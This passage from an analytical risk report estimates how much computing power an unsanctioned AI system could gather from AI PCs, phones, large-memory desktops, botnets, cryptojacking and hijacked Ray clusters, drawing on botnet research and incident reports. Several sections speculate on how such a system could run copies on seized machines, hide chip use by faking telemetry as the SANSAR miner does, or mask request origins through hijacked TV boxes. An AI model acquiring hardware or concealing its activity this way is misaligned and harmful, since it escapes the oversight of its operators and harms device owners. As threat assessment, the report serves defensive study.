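The rule applies to a single conversation, but a machine can serve several with each pass through the parameters. With eight requests at once, the Dell's total rose from 11 to 35 tokens per second. The Corsair, with more than twice the bandwidth, also reached 35, and the ASUS reached 40. With that many requests, computing power mattered more than memory bandwidth. An unsanctioned system running eight copies of itself on one such machine would get about three times the output of a single copy, but each copy would write only four or five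 tokens per second.

AMD's machines keep up with Nvidia's better on short texts than on long ones. At the longest texts Tom's Hardware tried, the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 took twice as long as Nvidia's DGX Spark and used twice the energy per token. A newer AMD chip, the PRO 495, supports 192 gigabytes of memory but is no faster than a good 395 machine, according to Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026). Kampman (2026) found in *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* that Apple's M4 Max generated text faster than both Nvidia's GB10 and AMD's chip.

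All of these machines use little power. The PRO 495 machine drew 198 watts at its peak, Nvidia rates the GB10 chip at 140 watts, and Geerling's Mac Studio drew under 10 watts when idle. But they run models too slowly to make good servers. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running language models, found that the DGX Spark could load models as large as gpt-oss-120b but was better suited to experimenting with them than to serving them to users.

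### How many devices there are

Forecasts by the market research firms Gartner and IDC imply shipments of about 240 million AI PCs from 2024 through 2026. Gartner (2025) projected 77.8 million for 2025, or 31% of all PCs, which implies a total market of about 251 million. It put the AI PC share for 2024 at 15.6%, or about 39 million if the market was the same size. For 2026 Gartner forecast 143 million, or 54.7% of all PCs, but it did so before memory prices surged. IDC now expects PC shipments to fall 11.3% in 2026, and applying Gartner's share to that smaller market gives about 122 million.

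Macs sold between late 2020 and 2023 also have neural processors and would add tens of millions of older, weaker units to the count. The high case in the table below includes them.

The phone estimate involves more guesswork. Makers shipped about 1.25 billion smartphones a year before the shortage. If 20% of those sold in 2024 had a neural processor and enough memory to run a small language model, 30% did in 2025, and 40% of about 1 billion do in 2026, the total is about a billion such phones.

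| Class | Low, million devices × H100e = million H100e | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with neural processors | 200 × 0.005 = 1.0 | 240 × 0.02 = 4.8 | 320 × 0.05 = 16 |
| Phones | 600 × 0.01 = 6.0 | 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 | 1,300 × 0.03 = 39 |
| Machines with 64 GB or more | 1 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| **Total** | **about 7** | **about 25** | **about 56** |

The middle case uses 40 TOPS for every PC and phone. The low case for PCs uses 10 TOPS, close to the performance of the first Intel chips sold for AI PCs, and the high case also includes built-in graphics. Separate graphics chips are counted with consumer cards instead.

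Apple doesn't publish how many Macs it sells with each memory size, so the last row is the least certain. If 2% of about 25 million Macs sold a year had 64 gigabytes or more, that would be 2.5 million over five years. AMD's and Nvidia's machines have been on sale only since 2025 and might add half a million. Nvidia advertises the RTX Spark at up to 1 petaflop in 4-bit precision. As with its gaming cards, the 8-bit speed without sparsity is a quarter of that, or 0.13 H100e. Most Macs are slower, so the middle case uses 0.05.

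### Which part could matter

Phones supply four-fifths of the middle total but are its least useful part. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has room for a model of perhaps 4 billion parameters alongside the operating system and apps. Its battery holds 15 to 20 watt-hours, so running the chip at 5 watts would drain it in three or four hours. Apple and Google review the apps in their stores and can remove harmful ones, and their operating systems pause most apps that the owner isn't using.

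Thin laptops are a little better. Most have 16 gigabytes of memory, which the model must share with Windows and open programs, and they spend much of the day asleep. Their neural processors could still help an intruder who doesn't need to pool many computers. Clark describes a malware prototype from the security company Dreadnode that ran a small model on the victim's computer. He notes that most computers have neither a built-in model nor a chip powerful enough to run one, though Copilot+ laptops are starting to change that.

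The 3 million large-memory machines account for less than 1% of the middle total, but they compare much better on memory capacity and bandwidth. At 100 GB each, they have about 300 petabytes of memory, a sixth as much as all consumer graphics cards. At 400 GB/s each, they can together read as much data per second as 360,000 H100s. Many are desktops that stay plugged in.

If an unsanctioned system captured 1% of them, it would have 30,000 machines with a nominal 1,500 H100e of computing power. That is far less than a large data centre has, but each machine could run its own copy of a model with nearly 100 billion parameters without exchanging data with other machines. A model that size is about four times as large as a 16-gigabyte gaming card can hold. The machines would be harder to find than gaming PCs, because there is only about one for every 60 desktop graphics cards.

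### What the memory shortage has changed

Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade* gives a projection that contract prices for PC memory would rise by a record 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. In October, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a forecast of a further rise of 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter.

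The shortage has affected large-memory machines most directly. The DGX Spark cost about $4,000 when it went on sale in October 2025. By late November 2026, a 128-gigabyte GB10 machine in stock cost $7,901, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). The cheapest 128-gigabyte machine cost $6,000 with an RTX Spark and $3,500 with AMD's 395 chip. Apple stopped offering the previous 512-gigabyte Mac Studio during the shortage, according to iClarified's *M5 Max and M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026), and brought that capacity back in August.

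The effect on ordinary PCs is harder to measure. Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* reports that PC shipments fell by more than a fifth in the third quarter, while Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (2026) found that shipments of PC processors fell by only 6.5% from a year earlier. Even a 20% fall in PC shipments over the whole year would mean only about 12 million fewer AI PCs, or 5% of the stock.

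Phone shipments fell in the third quarter by 20% according to Counterpoint (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*) and by 22% according to IDC (Hodges, 2026, *Smartphone sales fall 22% in Q3*). Cheap phones probably account for most of the drop. Gartner (2026) expected buyers of basic phones to leave the market five times faster than buyers of premium phones, so shipments of AI-capable phones should fall by less than total shipments.

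IDC expects no meaningful relief before the end of 2027. Its analysts Ubrani and Reith (2026) expect makers to keep prices down by lowering specifications. RTX Spark laptops start at $2,599, according to *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026), and TechSpot describes a prototype with the full chip and only 24 gigabytes of memory. A laptop like that adds as much to the nominal total as a 128-gigabyte machine, but it can't hold a model much larger than a gaming card can.

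## Stolen machines: botnets and cryptojacking on ordinary computers

The largest botnets have each had millions of machines, several times as many as volunteers ever lent to one project, but they would have been of very little use for AI. Counting only their processors, none of the botnets described here had more nominal compute than about 500 H100e, or 63 servers with eight H100s each. A botnet of similar size today might have 66,000 H100e, almost all of it in the minority of infected PCs that have a separate graphics card.

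### How a botnet works

Operators infect machines in bulk by sending malicious attachments, tampering with websites so that visitors' computers pick up malware, or having malware installed on cheap devices before they are sold. An infected machine, or bot, then periodically contacts a command server to report in and collect instructions.

Torpig, which stole bank details in the late 2000s, is unusually well documented because researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara controlled it for ten days in 2009. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) reports that its bots uploaded stolen data every 20 minutes. A separate program, Mebroot, had installed Torpig and checked its own server every two hours for new modules. Mebroot did no harm by itself, but it installed whatever its operators sent, so they could put the same machines to a new use without reinfecting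 them.

Operators can therefore rent their machines out. In pay-per-install, a customer pays a botnet operator to install a program on already infected computers. Around 2013, a thousand infected PCs in Asia cost $5 to $10.

Defenders usually attack the command server, because bots that can't reach it get no commands. Some operators avoid depending on one server by letting bots pass commands to each other. Torpig's bots instead used the date to compute a list of web addresses to try. The Santa Barbara team computed the same list and registered the coming weeks' addresses before the operators did, so the bots reported to the researchers until the operators sent out an update that changed the list.

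Losing contact with the operator doesn't remove malware from a computer. The team that took over the Torpig botnet could have sent a command to uninstall the malware, but decided against it because they couldn't predict what it would do to the victims' machines (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, 2011). By November 2009, about 50,000 Torpig bots were online at once, as many as during the takeover. That year, an industry group blocked most of the addresses used by Conficker, a much larger botnet of Windows PCs. Its operators lost most of their control, but millions of PCs stayed infected for years.

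### Why reported sizes mislead

Researchers can count most botnets only by the internet addresses that contact a server. Bots in the Torpig botnet also sent an identifier based on the computer's hard disk, so researchers could count machines too. In ten days they saw 1,247,642 addresses but only 182,914 machines. The median number of machines online at once was 49,272, about 4% of the number of addresses.

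Counting IP addresses can overstate the number of infected machines because internet providers keep giving home connections new addresses. One infected computer had 694 addresses in ten days. Over a single hour, the numbers of addresses and machines differed by about 1%, but the error grows with time. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a day's count of addresses overstated the size of the Torpig botnet by 36.5%.

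Böck and colleagues correct for this using how long each provider's customers keep an address. If addresses last *d* days and researchers watch for *T* days, then:

**machines ≈ addresses × d ÷ (d + T)**

If addresses last one day and the watch lasts 28 days, each machine appears under 29 addresses on average, so 29,000 addresses mean about 1,000 machines. The method needs a separate calculation for each network because some providers change addresses daily and others keep them for weeks. For Hajime and Mirai, two botnets of internet-connected devices, the team estimates that its 28-day counts were 52% and 69% more accurate than those of the best earlier methods.

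Even an accurate count of infected machines doesn't show how many can work at the same time. *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* (Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues, 2007) tracked botnets whose command channels announced how many members they had. Botnets with more than 100,000 infections normally had a few thousand machines online, which the researchers attributed to command servers that couldn't handle more and to the rapid turnover of bots. In these botnets, counting addresses gave lower totals than counting user names, about 100,000 against more than 450,000, the opposite of what happened with Torpig.

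Security firms have reasons to prefer large botnet counts. eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency found botnet estimates inaccurate partly because the incentive to exaggerate was so strong. Firms can also disagree widely about the size of the same botnet. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that counts of the Mac botnet Flashback on one day in 2012 ranged from over half a million to 1 million, and that one firm later reported that infections had fallen to tens of thousands.

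### The largest cases

The counts in the table measure different things, and most probably overstate how many machines were online at once. eWeek gives the range commonly reported for Conficker. Estimates for ZeroAccess, a botnet of Windows PCs that committed advertising fraud and mined Bitcoin, ranged from 1.2 to 9 million machines. The security company Proofpoint counted the machines infected by Smominru, which mined Monero, a cryptocurrency suited to mining on ordinary processors. Google gave the BadBox 2.0 figure when it sued the operators in 2025. The last two rows come from The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026), which reports research by XLab, a team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin.

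| Botnet | Year | Reported size | Mostly | Nominal H100e, processors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 2009 | 7–9 million infected | Windows PCs | 140–180 |
| ZeroAccess | 2013 | up to 9 million infected, 1 million online | Windows PCs | 450, or 50 online |
| Smominru | 2018 | 526,000 infected | Windows servers | 130 |
| BadBox 2.0 | 2025 | over 10 million infected | Android TV boxes and similar devices | 500 |
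| Kimwolf | 2026 | over 2 million infected | Android TV boxes | 100 |
| GreedyRat | 2026 | over 100,000 active daily | Android TV boxes | 5 |

The last column uses assumed rates, in 8-bit operations per second: 0.04 trillion for a 2009 PC, 0.1 trillion for a 2013 PC or a cheap TV box, and 0.5 trillion for a 2018 server. These are rough guesses from core counts and clock speeds. If the true rates were all four times higher, the largest botnet would still have only 2,000 H100e, or 0.004% of the AI chips sold by late 2026.

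The PC botnets captured a much larger share of the world's desktops and laptops than Folding@home, which attracted about 0.05% of them. More than a billion PCs were in use in 2009, so Conficker had at most 0.9%. ZeroAccess had about 0.5% of the 1.9 billion PCs in use in 2013, but its machines online at any one time made up only 0.05% of that total.

The GreedyRat count has the same problem as Torpig's. XLab's estimate of 100,000 machines a day is deliberately cautious. One account that the operators used to sell internet bandwidth showed more than 450,000 active machines in September 2026, and XLab collected over 660,000 device identifiers in all. Some of those identifiers may be fake, because the operators also rent out "cloud phones", which are virtual phones with invented identities that run on the infected boxes.

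### Storm and the supercomputers

In August 2007, the computer scientist Peter Gutmann wrote on a mailing list that the Storm botnet, run by criminals, was the world's most powerful supercomputer (Gutmann 2007, *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*). Storm mostly sent spam, and estimates of its size ranged from 1 to 10 million PCs. Gutmann compared it with BlueGene/L, the top-ranked machine, which had 128,000 processor cores. He assumed that a typical infected PC resembled those in a survey of gamers, with a single-core processor at about 2.8 GHz and 1 gigabyte of memory.

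The press repeated the claim within a week. Gaudin (2007), in *Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers*, reported that Storm easily overpowered the top supercomputers. Matt Sergeant of the email-security company MessageLabs went further in an interview quoted in Stevenson's *Storm worm more powerful than top supercomputers*, estimating that 2 million of Storm's machines would beat the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

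He was right in terms of theoretical peak speed. A 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 can do at most two 64-bit operations per clock cycle, or 5.6 gigaFLOP/s, so two million of them have a combined peak of 11.2 petaFLOP/s. The 500 supercomputers on the June 2007 ranking together reached 4.9 petaFLOP/s on the standard test, and BlueGene/L had a peak of 0.37. About 65,000 such PCs would match BlueGene/L's peak, and about 880,000 would match the whole list's combined test result.

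The number of PCs is the weakest part of the claim. Slashdot's *Storm Worm More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers* (2007) reports that Sergeant's figure of 2 million was the number of different computers MessageLabs saw sending Storm's spam on a given day. Email filters mostly identify senders by address, so some machines were probably counted more than once. Sergeant also guessed that the botnet was running at a tenth of its capacity and might have 50 million computers, because spam sometimes rose to five or ten times the usual level. The same machines could equally have been sending more spam.

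Thorsten Holz and colleagues later explored Storm's network from the inside and found between 5,000 and 40,000 machines online at once. By then Microsoft had started removing Storm through Windows updates, so there may have been more machines online in August. Even 40,000 Pentium 4s have a combined peak of 0.22 petaFLOP/s, less than BlueGene/L's.

The test used to rank supercomputers also needs processors to exchange results constantly, which home connections can't support. Weimer (2007) replied to Gutmann on the mailing list that grids, loose collections of separate computers, would be a fairer comparison. Gutmann accepted that real supercomputers would probably win on the usual tests, according to ABC News' *The Internet's Public Enemy Number One*.

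Sergeant's claim is even weaker for AI. A Pentium 4 does 11.2 gigaFLOP/s at 32 bits, so his 2 million machines would equal about 330 H100s at that precision. If they were no faster at 8 bits, they would come to 11 H100e. None had enough memory for a model with 8 billion parameters, even at 4 bits per parameter.

### What mining income shows

Mining income is a better measure of a botnet's computing power than a count of its addresses, because the income depends on how many guesses the machines make. *Botcoin* (2014), by Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, measured this income using Bitcoin's public record of payments. The team collected about 2,000 mining programs belonging to 10 botnets, found the accounts they mined for, and added up the payments from mining pools. The total was about 4,000 bitcoins in two years. One botnet, BMControl, earned 3,000 of those in a year, worth roughly $46,000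 when it received them. The part of ZeroAccess that the researchers could follow earned 486 bitcoins in a year, worth about $8,000.

BMControl's mining speed suggests that few of its victims had a powerful graphics card, though the malware may not have been set up to use every card it found. The botnet had about 16,000 bots a day, each making 3.75 million guesses per second on average. A low-end PC of the time could do about that with its processor, whereas the best gaming card made 500 million. If one bot in a hundred had been mining on such a card, the average would have more than doubled.

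FeodalCash, which paid other botnet operators to install its mining program, peaked at 250 billion guesses per second, the output of about 62,500 low-end PCs. If each PC performs 0.1 trillion 8-bit operations per second, together they equal 3 H100e.

Some criminals targeted better hardware. One mining program was disguised as a game, presumably because people who download games tend to own graphics cards. In its last months it made about 4 billion guesses per second, which would take 1,000 ordinary PCs or 80 typical gaming PCs.

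Bitcoin mining on PCs stopped being worthwhile once purpose-built machines took over. Huang and colleagues calculated that the daily income from one processor fell from 20 cents to 0.2 cents. Criminals moved to other currencies, especially Monero, which launched in 2014. Monero's mining algorithm, like Ethereum's, relied on memory to keep out purpose-built machines, and its developers also changed it repeatedly.

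Monero hides its payments, so nobody can look them up in a public record. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) instead used the payment totals that many mining pools publish for each account. They gathered about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and kept the 1.2 million connected with mining, of which about 1 million were miners and the rest supporting programs. They found the accounts the samples mined for by running the samples in isolation or inspecting their code. The published payments to those accounts added up to 741,000 moneros, worth an estimated $58 million, or 4.37% of all moneros in circulation.

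The study also grouped samples that shared accounts or servers into 2,235 campaigns. Ten of them earned 60% of the total, and one, which the researchers named Freebuf, earned 22%. Nine in ten campaigns earned less than 100 monero.

The 4.37% is best read as a minimum because it leaves out mining in web browsers, malware samples that few antivirus programs recognised, and MinerGate, a pool that published no payments although nearly 5,000 of the accounts used it. It also measures coins rather than computing power. Monero issued coins faster in its early years, so a campaign that started in 2014 could collect many with few machines. One such campaign earned 20,694 moneros, worth only $38,000 when the pools paid them out.

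### From Monero's hash rate to H100s

Cryptojackers' share of the coins mined can give a rough idea of how much computing power they control today. The calculation below assumes that malware still does 4.4% of the mining. It also assumes plausible round numbers for the network's hash rate and the speeds of a typical infected processor.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Guesses per second, whole Monero network (assumed) | 5 billion |
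| Malware's share, 4.4% | 220 million |
| Guesses per second, one infected processor (assumed) | 2,000 |
| Infected processors mining at once | 110,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second, one processor (assumed) | 0.5 trillion |
| Total 8-bit operations per second | 55,000 trillion |
| Divided by 1,979 trillion for one H100 | 28 H100e |

The assumed 2,000 guesses per second strongly affects the estimated number of processors but has much less effect on the estimated total computing power. A processor that mines twice as fast is usually about twice as fast at AI work too, so the botnet would need half as many processors for about the same total. If every processor on the network were stolen, the total would be about 630 H100e.

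Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's evidence on individual campaigns also points to small numbers. After they reported Freebuf's accounts, a pool operator told them that two of the accounts had received work from 5,352 and 8,099 IP addresses. If each address were one processor at 0.00025 H100e, the two accounts together would come to about 3 H100e. The true number could be higher, because some operators send all their bots' work through one server, or lower, because a machine whose address changes is counted more than once.

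### The minority with graphics cards

All these figures are for processors, and operators of mining malware have had little reason to seek out graphics cards since Ethereum stopped using them. The cards would be more useful to an AI system. A botnet of 9 million PCs today would match the highest estimates for Conficker and ZeroAccess. If 12% of them had a separate graphics chip, the share Jon Peddie's firm forecasts for the end of the decade, that would be about 1.1 million machines. At 0.06 H100e each, the average in the middle estimate for consumer cards, they would have a nominal 66,000 H100e. The processors of all 9 million PCs would add about 2,300.

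If one machine in nine were online at any moment, as in ZeroAccess, the cards would provide about 7,300 H100e, or about 18,000 at Torpig's proportion of 27%. Both figures are probably too high, because malware spreads best among neglected computers. If infected PCs were half as likely as others to have a graphics card and the cards were half as fast, the ZeroAccess figure would fall to about 1,800 H100e. Nobody has assembled such a pool, and nearly all the work of infecting those 9 million PCs would go into machines with no useful card.

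An operator who wanted the best hardware would do better to attack cloud servers and AI clusters.

### What keeps botnets small

Mining makes a computer hot, noisy and slow, so owners notice. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that some miners run only while the computer is idle, or cut back when the owner opens a program that shows what is using the processor. This hides the malware but gives it less computing time. A language model running at full load on somebody's graphics card would be just as noticeable.

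Machines also drop out because owners install updates, run antivirus software or buy a new PC. Spikes in the Bitcoin botnets' daily income suggest that half of the infected PCs stopped mining within about a week. Botnets have to keep infecting new machines to stay the same size, as Torpig did. Criminals also lose machines to rivals, because two miners can't both have the whole processor and mining malware commonly removes any other miner it finds.

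Keeping software up to date on other people's machines is harder than installing it once. When Monero changed its algorithm, miners running the old software earned nothing. Of all the campaigns Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had identified, 72% were no longer receiving payments after the change in April 2018, 89% after October 2018 and 96% after March 2019. They attribute this to the algorithm changes, although some campaigns would have ended anyway, and they note that others might still have been updating after the last change. A stolen AI model may stay useful for longer, since nobody outside can suddenly make its results worthless, but the operator would have to send each machine several gigabytes to replace it.

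Mining pools can ban accounts too. On criminal forums, some users advised keeping a botnet below 2,000 machines to avoid a pool's attention. Bans did less damage than algorithm changes. The operators of Freebuf and of USA-138, another large campaign, moved to a different pool.

Official takedowns have a similar weakness. On 9 November 2026, XLab and its partners seized one of GreedyRat's main web addresses and cut off the operators' control. XLab warned that the operators could regain it at any time through the boxes' own update system. By then the botnet had been running for about four years.

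The low income per machine discourages operators from growing much further. Monero issues about 432 coins a day. At the assumed hash rate and a price of $300 per coin, a processor making 2,000 guesses per second nonstop would earn about 5 cents a day. It would use perhaps 1.5 kilowatt-hours a day, costing the owner 15 cents, so this kind of mining is profitable only for someone who doesn't pay for the electricity. ZeroAccess's victims likewise paid an estimated $20,000 for electricity while its operators earned $8,000.

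### Why operators sell connections instead

Huang and colleagues distinguish between two things a botnet can sell, its computing power and its many internet addresses. Spam and click fraud, in which bots pretend to be people clicking on adverts, rely on the addresses. Researchers have estimated that spam and click fraud bring in millions of dollars, far more than the Bitcoin botnets made. Mining was mostly a sideline for operators who already controlled the processors.

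Networks of Android TV boxes follow the same pattern. GreedyRat's boxes run programs from legitimate companies that pay people about $0.20 per gigabyte to share their home connections. The companies' customers route traffic through these connections, so it appears to come from ordinary households. One pool of 100,000 boxes earned about $4,500 in July 2026, or 4.5 cents per box. XLab estimates that the whole operation makes about 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) a month from bandwidth, advertising fraud, and renting out connections and cloud phones. That is 70 cents a month per box if the network has 100,000 boxes, or 16 cents if it has 450,000.

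A box with a fifth of a PC's processing power could earn at most 30 cents a month mining Monero under the assumptions above. It would probably earn much less, because the algorithm works best with over 2 gigabytes of memory and cheap boxes often have 2 gigabytes or less. Sharing bandwidth pays about as well or better and leaves the processor nearly idle, so the box doesn't overheat and its owner has no reason to open it up.

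Flooding a website with traffic also depends on internet connections. If each of Kimwolf's 2 million boxes could send 10 megabits per second, the botnet could send 20 terabits per second, and faster processors wouldn't increase that. An AI system might find the connections useful for hiding where its requests come from, but the boxes are almost useless for running models.

### Whether better hacking would raise the limit

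The shares captured in the past reflect how hard it was to break into computers, and AI may be changing that. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, point out that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms, malware that spreads by itself, which infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made such attacks much harder, and states have carried out the recent major ones.

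Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle is finding flaws in widely used software that let malware take over a machine without the user doing anything. WannaCry and NotPetya, the destructive worms of 2017, used flaws that the US National Security Agency had found and somebody had leaked. In a survey that ended in January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers find such flaws within three months. The median expert said 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late, given how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos develops attacks. The survey had only about 20 respondents, who disagreed about how much a head start for defenders would help.

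If a worm infected 30 million PCs today, and graphics cards were as common among them as among other PCs, it would control a nominal 220,000 H100e, or 0.4% of the AI chips sold by late 2026. But a worm on that scale is very visible. WannaCry caused an estimated $1 billion of damage even though a kill switch that its makers had left in by accident stopped it after seven hours. Software companies, internet providers and police would all start removing a new worm as soon as they saw it, and a system that needed the infected machines for months would have to keep control of them despite those efforts.

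## Hijacked cloud accounts and machine-learning clusters

In the largest known hijacking of AI servers, attackers probably held about 1,000 H100e at one time, some of it for at least seven months. The true figure could be five times higher or lower, because nobody has published a count of the chips. At 1,000 H100e, the few thousand hijacked servers had roughly twice the nominal compute of the processors in BadBox 2.0's 10 million devices.

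### What one server is worth

A server with eight H100s has about as much computing power as 1,050 PCs in the hypothetical botnet of 9 million modern PCs. That botnet would have about 68,000 H100e, or 0.0076 per PC, counting both graphics cards and processors. If none of the PCs had a separate graphics card, the server would equal about 31,000 of them.

The server is also more useful than the same compute spread across homes. Its 640 gigabytes of video memory are in one machine, with fast links between the chips. That is enough to hold a model of nearly a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, with a quarter of the memory kept free. The server runs day and night, whereas only about a quarter of Torpig's bots were online at any moment.

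Most hijacked servers are much weaker than this. Criminals take whatever they can reach, including small test machines and machines that only forward requests to a model running somewhere else. A count of hijacked servers therefore shows little about how many AI chips criminals control.

### How servers become exposed

Companies that train or run large models usually spread the work over a cluster of machines. Ray, an open-source program, tracks the machines in a cluster and sends them jobs. It was built for closed networks, so it runs jobs without checking who sent them. Many users still leave its control page reachable from the internet. Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that some widely copied set-up files could expose the page by default.

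Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four other flaws that researchers reported in late 2023 but regards this one as a feature. Vulnerability databases mark it as "disputed", and many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so a security team may never learn about it.

Attackers also get in with leaked credentials. On hijacked Ray machines, Oligo found database passwords, cloud logins and access keys for OpenAI's models. Someone with a stolen cloud login may be able to rent new machines at the owner's expense, up to the provider's limits for that account.

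In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's report on a later campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand in the company's first investigation. They confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already hijacked, and some were decoys set up to study attackers. However, the count may understate the number of machines exposed, because it is based on Ray's control pages, and a single page can control more than a thousand machines.

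TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* describes a smaller survey of 98 servers that ran OpenWebUI, a chat interface for AI models, without requiring a login. Attackers had already compromised 45 of them, and some infections had lasted over a year. The sample is far too small, and the software too different, to apply this rate to exposed Ray servers, where it would mean more than 100,000 hijacked machines. The security company GreyNoise recorded about 80,000 requests from attackers mapping exposed AI model servers. These requests show how actively criminals are searching, but not how many servers they have broken into.

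### ShadowRay, 2023 to 2024

Oligo gave the name ShadowRay to the first campaign against Ray clusters. The earliest sign of it dates from 5 September 2023, and the first mining program Oligo noticed was installed on 21 February 2024. Oligo found hundreds of hijacked clusters containing thousands of servers, at organizations including universities, medical companies and video analytics firms. Most of the machines had graphics processors, and attackers had controlled some of them for at least seven months.

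The campaign had no clear end. Oligo reported the infected clusters it found, but Anyscale didn't change the behaviour that let attackers in, and some companies were still exposed when Oligo published its report.

### The billion-dollar figure

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, dropped the "might" and reported this as the value of the machines that attackers had compromised. The figure can't be converted directly into computing power, because Oligo didn't say whether it meant rent or purchase price, or what period it covered.

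The report gives one price, up to $858,480 a year for a graphics server rented on demand from Amazon. That is $98 an hour, about what Amazon charged for eight H100s at the time. The table compares two readings of the headline value with estimates based on the number of servers. Oligo reported "thousands" of servers, and I assume 3,000. I count an A100, the H100's predecessor, as 0.32 H100e, and an A6000, a workstation card that Oligo found on one hijacked machine, as about 0.16.

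| Assumption | Nominal H100e |
|---|---|
| $1 billion is the purchase price of H100s at $25,000 each | 40,000 |
| $1 billion is a year's rent for eight-H100 servers | 9,300 |
| 3,000 servers with eight A100s each | 7,600 |
| 3,000 servers with one A100 each | 950 |
| 3,000 servers with one A6000 each | 470 |

A billion dollars a year in rent for 3,000 servers would be about $333,000 each, nearly two-fifths of the price of the most expensive machine. That would be plausible for a cluster training a large model, but not as an average across hundreds of clusters at universities and small companies. On-demand rent is also the highest price a cloud customer normally pays.

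Mining records provide a weak check on estimates of the attackers' hardware. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a pool for Zephyr, a cryptocurrency related to Monero. An account with a billion dollars of hardware mining there should have ranked much higher. But the attackers used several pools, and Zephyr is mined mainly on CPUs, so the ranking is weak evidence about their graphics cards. The estimate of one A100 per server, or about 1,000 H100e, seems the most reasonable.

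### ShadowRay 2.0 and the group behind it

Lumelsky and Elbaz identified a second campaign in early November 2025 and found evidence that it might have begun in September 2024. The attackers kept their malware on the code-sharing site GitLab, and the infected machines checked there regularly for updates. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November. They moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November they opened a new account within two hours. The campaign was still running when Oligo published its report on 18 November.

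The largest hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines, and renting it on demand would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. That works out to $3,000 to $4,000 per machine, or less than 50 cents an hour. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines can't have had one. Even if the full $4 million had been spent on A100s at $3 an hour, it would have rented about 150 of them, or 48 H100e. The cluster therefore had at most about as much AI compute as six servers with eight H100s each.

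The attackers typically took only about 60% of a cluster's resources so that the owner wouldn't notice. On one machine with A100s, their miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's control page showed the graphics processors as idle. Several groups were competing for the same machines, so the total number of hijacked servers overstates what any one group controlled.

In August 2026, Oligo linked the campaign to TeamPCP, a group better known for tampering with open-source software, but couldn't establish whether TeamPCP was the same group as the attackers under a new name or a close collaborator. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers had remote access to one hijacked Ray cluster from 15 October to 2 November 2025. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian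 police charged two men later in August 2026 over their alleged membership of TeamPCP, though the charges don't establish who hijacked the Ray clusters.

### Hidden miners on exposed Ray clusters

Attackers were still breaking into Ray clusters in late October 2026, three years after the first signs of ShadowRay. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion that Elastic Security Labs investigated. The attackers listed the cluster's graphics processors before installing the SANSAR mining toolkit.

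SANSAR falsifies the readings an administrator would use to spot a busy chip. It shows utilization as 0%, temperature as 36 to 46°C and power as 100 to 200 watts, while an H100 at full load can draw 700 watts. An owner who relies on software running on the infected machine could miss the theft, but a power meter on the rack would still show the chip's real draw. An unsanctioned AI system could hide its use of a chip in the same way, although legitimate jobs on that chip would slow down or run out of memory.

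Elastic's account is more useful for judging how long attackers might stay hidden than for judging scale, since it documents a single intrusion.

### PoeLLM's 3,400 servers

PoeLLM is malware that infects servers running open-source AI tools, mines cryptocurrency on them and uses them to look for more victims. Kapko (2026) reports in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* that Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, counted more than 3,400 infected servers between April and early October 2026, and that the botnet was still growing. Its operator, who probably speaks Italian, hides the address of the command server in a poem on GitHub and can move the server by editing a few words.

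Most victims ran LiteLLM or Ollama, but Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports that hundreds ran a PDF converter or a code-hosting program. Those programs don't need an AI chip, and neither does LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to models elsewhere. Ollama runs models on the server itself but can use an ordinary processor.

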